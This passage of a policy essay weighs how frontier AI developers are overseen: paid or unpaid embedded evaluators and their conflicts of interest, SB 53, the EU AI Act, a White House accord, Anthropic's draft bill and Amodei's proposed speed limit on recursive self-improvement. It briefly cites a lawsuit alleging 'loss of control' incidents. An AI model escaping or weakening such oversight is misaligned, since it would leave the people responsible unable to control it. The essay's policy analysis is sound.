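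He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in the company. If they earn a fifth of it, each gives up $320,000 a year by not taking a job at the company they evaluate. He expects people to move back and forth between the two jobs, and compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to expose.

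His third worry is that the AI safety community is very small. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

The companies have answered some of these criticisms. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, METR and Transluce take no payment for their work, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Anthropic admits that the comparison with banks is imperfect. METR's November report is also evidence against the prediction that an unpaid evaluator will flatter the company hosting it.

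But refusing a fee doesn't remove every financial interest. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic in two years has a reason to be agreeable now, and an organisation that specialises in frontier models can't do much without access to them. OpenAI also reviews and approves the Transluce staff who take part. It may screen them only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but it is still unusual for the subject of an investigation to approve the investigators. Such relationships can become very close. For example, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire, to its credit, declined.

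Karpf's strongest point is about the force of law. American national banks pay fees for their supervision, but they can't dismiss the examiners. A similar law for AI could make companies pay into a common fund, let a public body choose the evaluators, and forbid companies to end assessments early. Evaluators' high pay would then be less of a problem, because the company being judged would no longer control it.

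Even that wouldn't let evaluators stop anything. METR can publish a warning, but Anthropic decides whether to act on it. Publicity can hurt a listed company, but only if customers, investors or officials respond.

### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, an amount Anthropic earns in revenue about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

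The law mostly holds companies to documents they wrote themselves. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own separate safety policy. He doubts that lawmakers could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand information, evaluate a model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which is much more likely to affect the company's decisions than a $1 million fine. But a company that withdraws a dangerous model from the market can still use it inside its own laboratory in California.

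Courts can act after something has gone wrong. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). OpenAI neither pays nor appoints the judge, who can order it to produce documents. An embedded assessor can't do that. But lawsuits are slow and usually require a harm, so they are better suited to repeated small failures than to a single irreversible one.

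The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, asks companies to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee everything. It isn't a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* says it doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

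### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's five principles

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

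The rule about blocking models decides what happens when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Under the leaked draft, the government would have to prove the danger, so models with unknown risks would tend to be released. They would tend to be held back if companies had to prove safety first. Scientists faced the same choice when they didn't know how well Fouchier's precautions worked. The word "imminent" makes proof harder, because a government may be unable to show that a disaster is near until it is too late to prevent it.

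On 30 November Amodei published a sequel to his September essay. It gave an early outline for legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. The government could block models that failed independent tests, and companies would have to accept embedded evaluators. The last two principles are a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

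Amodei now wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also thinks that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. In June 2025, he wrote against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). His current position is closer to that than to the draft his company had circulated a month earlier. The essay alone isn't enough to judge Anthropic's position, because lobbyists negotiate over the text of bills.

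Amodei's most novel proposal is a speed limit. Anthropic already bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

If each model could design and train its successor in 30 days, a company would get through about 12 generations a year without a wait. A 14-day wait would cut this to about eight, and a 90-day wait to about three. If a new model took a year to build, even the longer wait would make little difference. The rule therefore has most effect when AI is improving fastest, which is when people most need time to study it. The rule depends on inspectors being able to see what each model is doing, and on a definition of "safety work" that a company can't interpret too broadly.

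Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls this delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a real sacrifice, but Amodei announced it less than two weeks after the company raised its money, and Anthropic alone will decide when it ends.

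Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes pages about how to align AI but nothing about how to align the officials who would control it (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). He also fears that established companies would write the rules and shut out competitors. His company would gain from lighter regulation, but his concern about officials is fair. An agency that can hold back a model for safety reasons might also use that power to punish a company for annoying the president.

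In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues share some of this concern. They want to avoid any new regulator that others are likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. They would first specify when automated AI research becomes severely risky, and only then push companies to move resources away from the most dangerous work. Fixing the thresholds in advance would leave officials with less discretion. Courts could limit that discretion further by requiring an agency to give reasons and by hearing appeals quickly.

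Other politicians think pacing isn't enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, which Casar describes as "AI too powerful for humans to control". A ban would remove the need to weigh harms and benefits for each model. Someone would still have to decide which models it covered, and the people best able to measure what a model can do mostly work for the companies that want to build it.

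### Governments are competing too

A government can force a company to stop, which makes it the most powerful possible judge, but it also has its own interests. Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports that China called the plan a "Cold War playbook".

China has reason to be suspicious of a plan that would deny it advanced chips. But each government also benefits from believing that the other won't cooperate, because that gives it an excuse not to slow down. Washington and Beijing have taken one small step together, an agreement to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his sequel. The hotline may stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what anyone builds.

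Trump can also veto any bill Congress passes. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that after November's elections Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. With four Republican senators, they could reach the 60 votes normally needed to pass a bill. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to vote against Trump. Wiblin wants strong AI laws but thinks smaller measures have better prospects, such as protecting whistleblowers or making companies prevent the theft of their models.

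### Who sets the acceptable level of risk?

All these judges could be honest, well informed and secure in their jobs without anyone having decided how much risk they should allow.

| Arrangement | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The public's say |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's directors and managers | None |
| Embedded evaluators | The company they evaluate | Can read what survives redaction |
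| White House Accord | Each company, under its own board | None beyond electing the president |
| SB 53 | Each company, which must publish its thresholds | Elects the lawmakers and the attorney general |
| Amodei's proposed law | Congress or an agency | Elects Congress |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Congress, for everything the ban covers | Elects Congress |

Outside evaluators can measure the risk, but the company still decides whether to accept it. If METR reported a 3% chance of catastrophe, Anthropic could agree with the estimate and still continue, because no rule forbids taking a 3% risk. The Brookhaven physicists likewise chose their own safety margin, and Kent later questioned their right to do so.

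The public's general wishes are fairly clear. In polls that Wiblin cites, 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2% say too slowly, and four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if the rules slow development. But the polls didn't measure how much risk people would accept. A person who wants AI to advance more slowly might accept a one in a thousand chance of disaster, or no chance at all.

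Elections are an imprecise way to find out how much risk from AI the public will accept. Wiblin reckons AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for November's backlash, so even voters who cared about it were also voting on other issues. None of these arrangements includes anything like the Cambridge residents' board. Congress could ask a randomly chosen group to hear the evidence on AI in the same way and recommend a limit before the next generation of models exists. Americans couldn't accept the risk on behalf of other countries, but they could at least tell the companies how much risk they refuse to accept for themselves.
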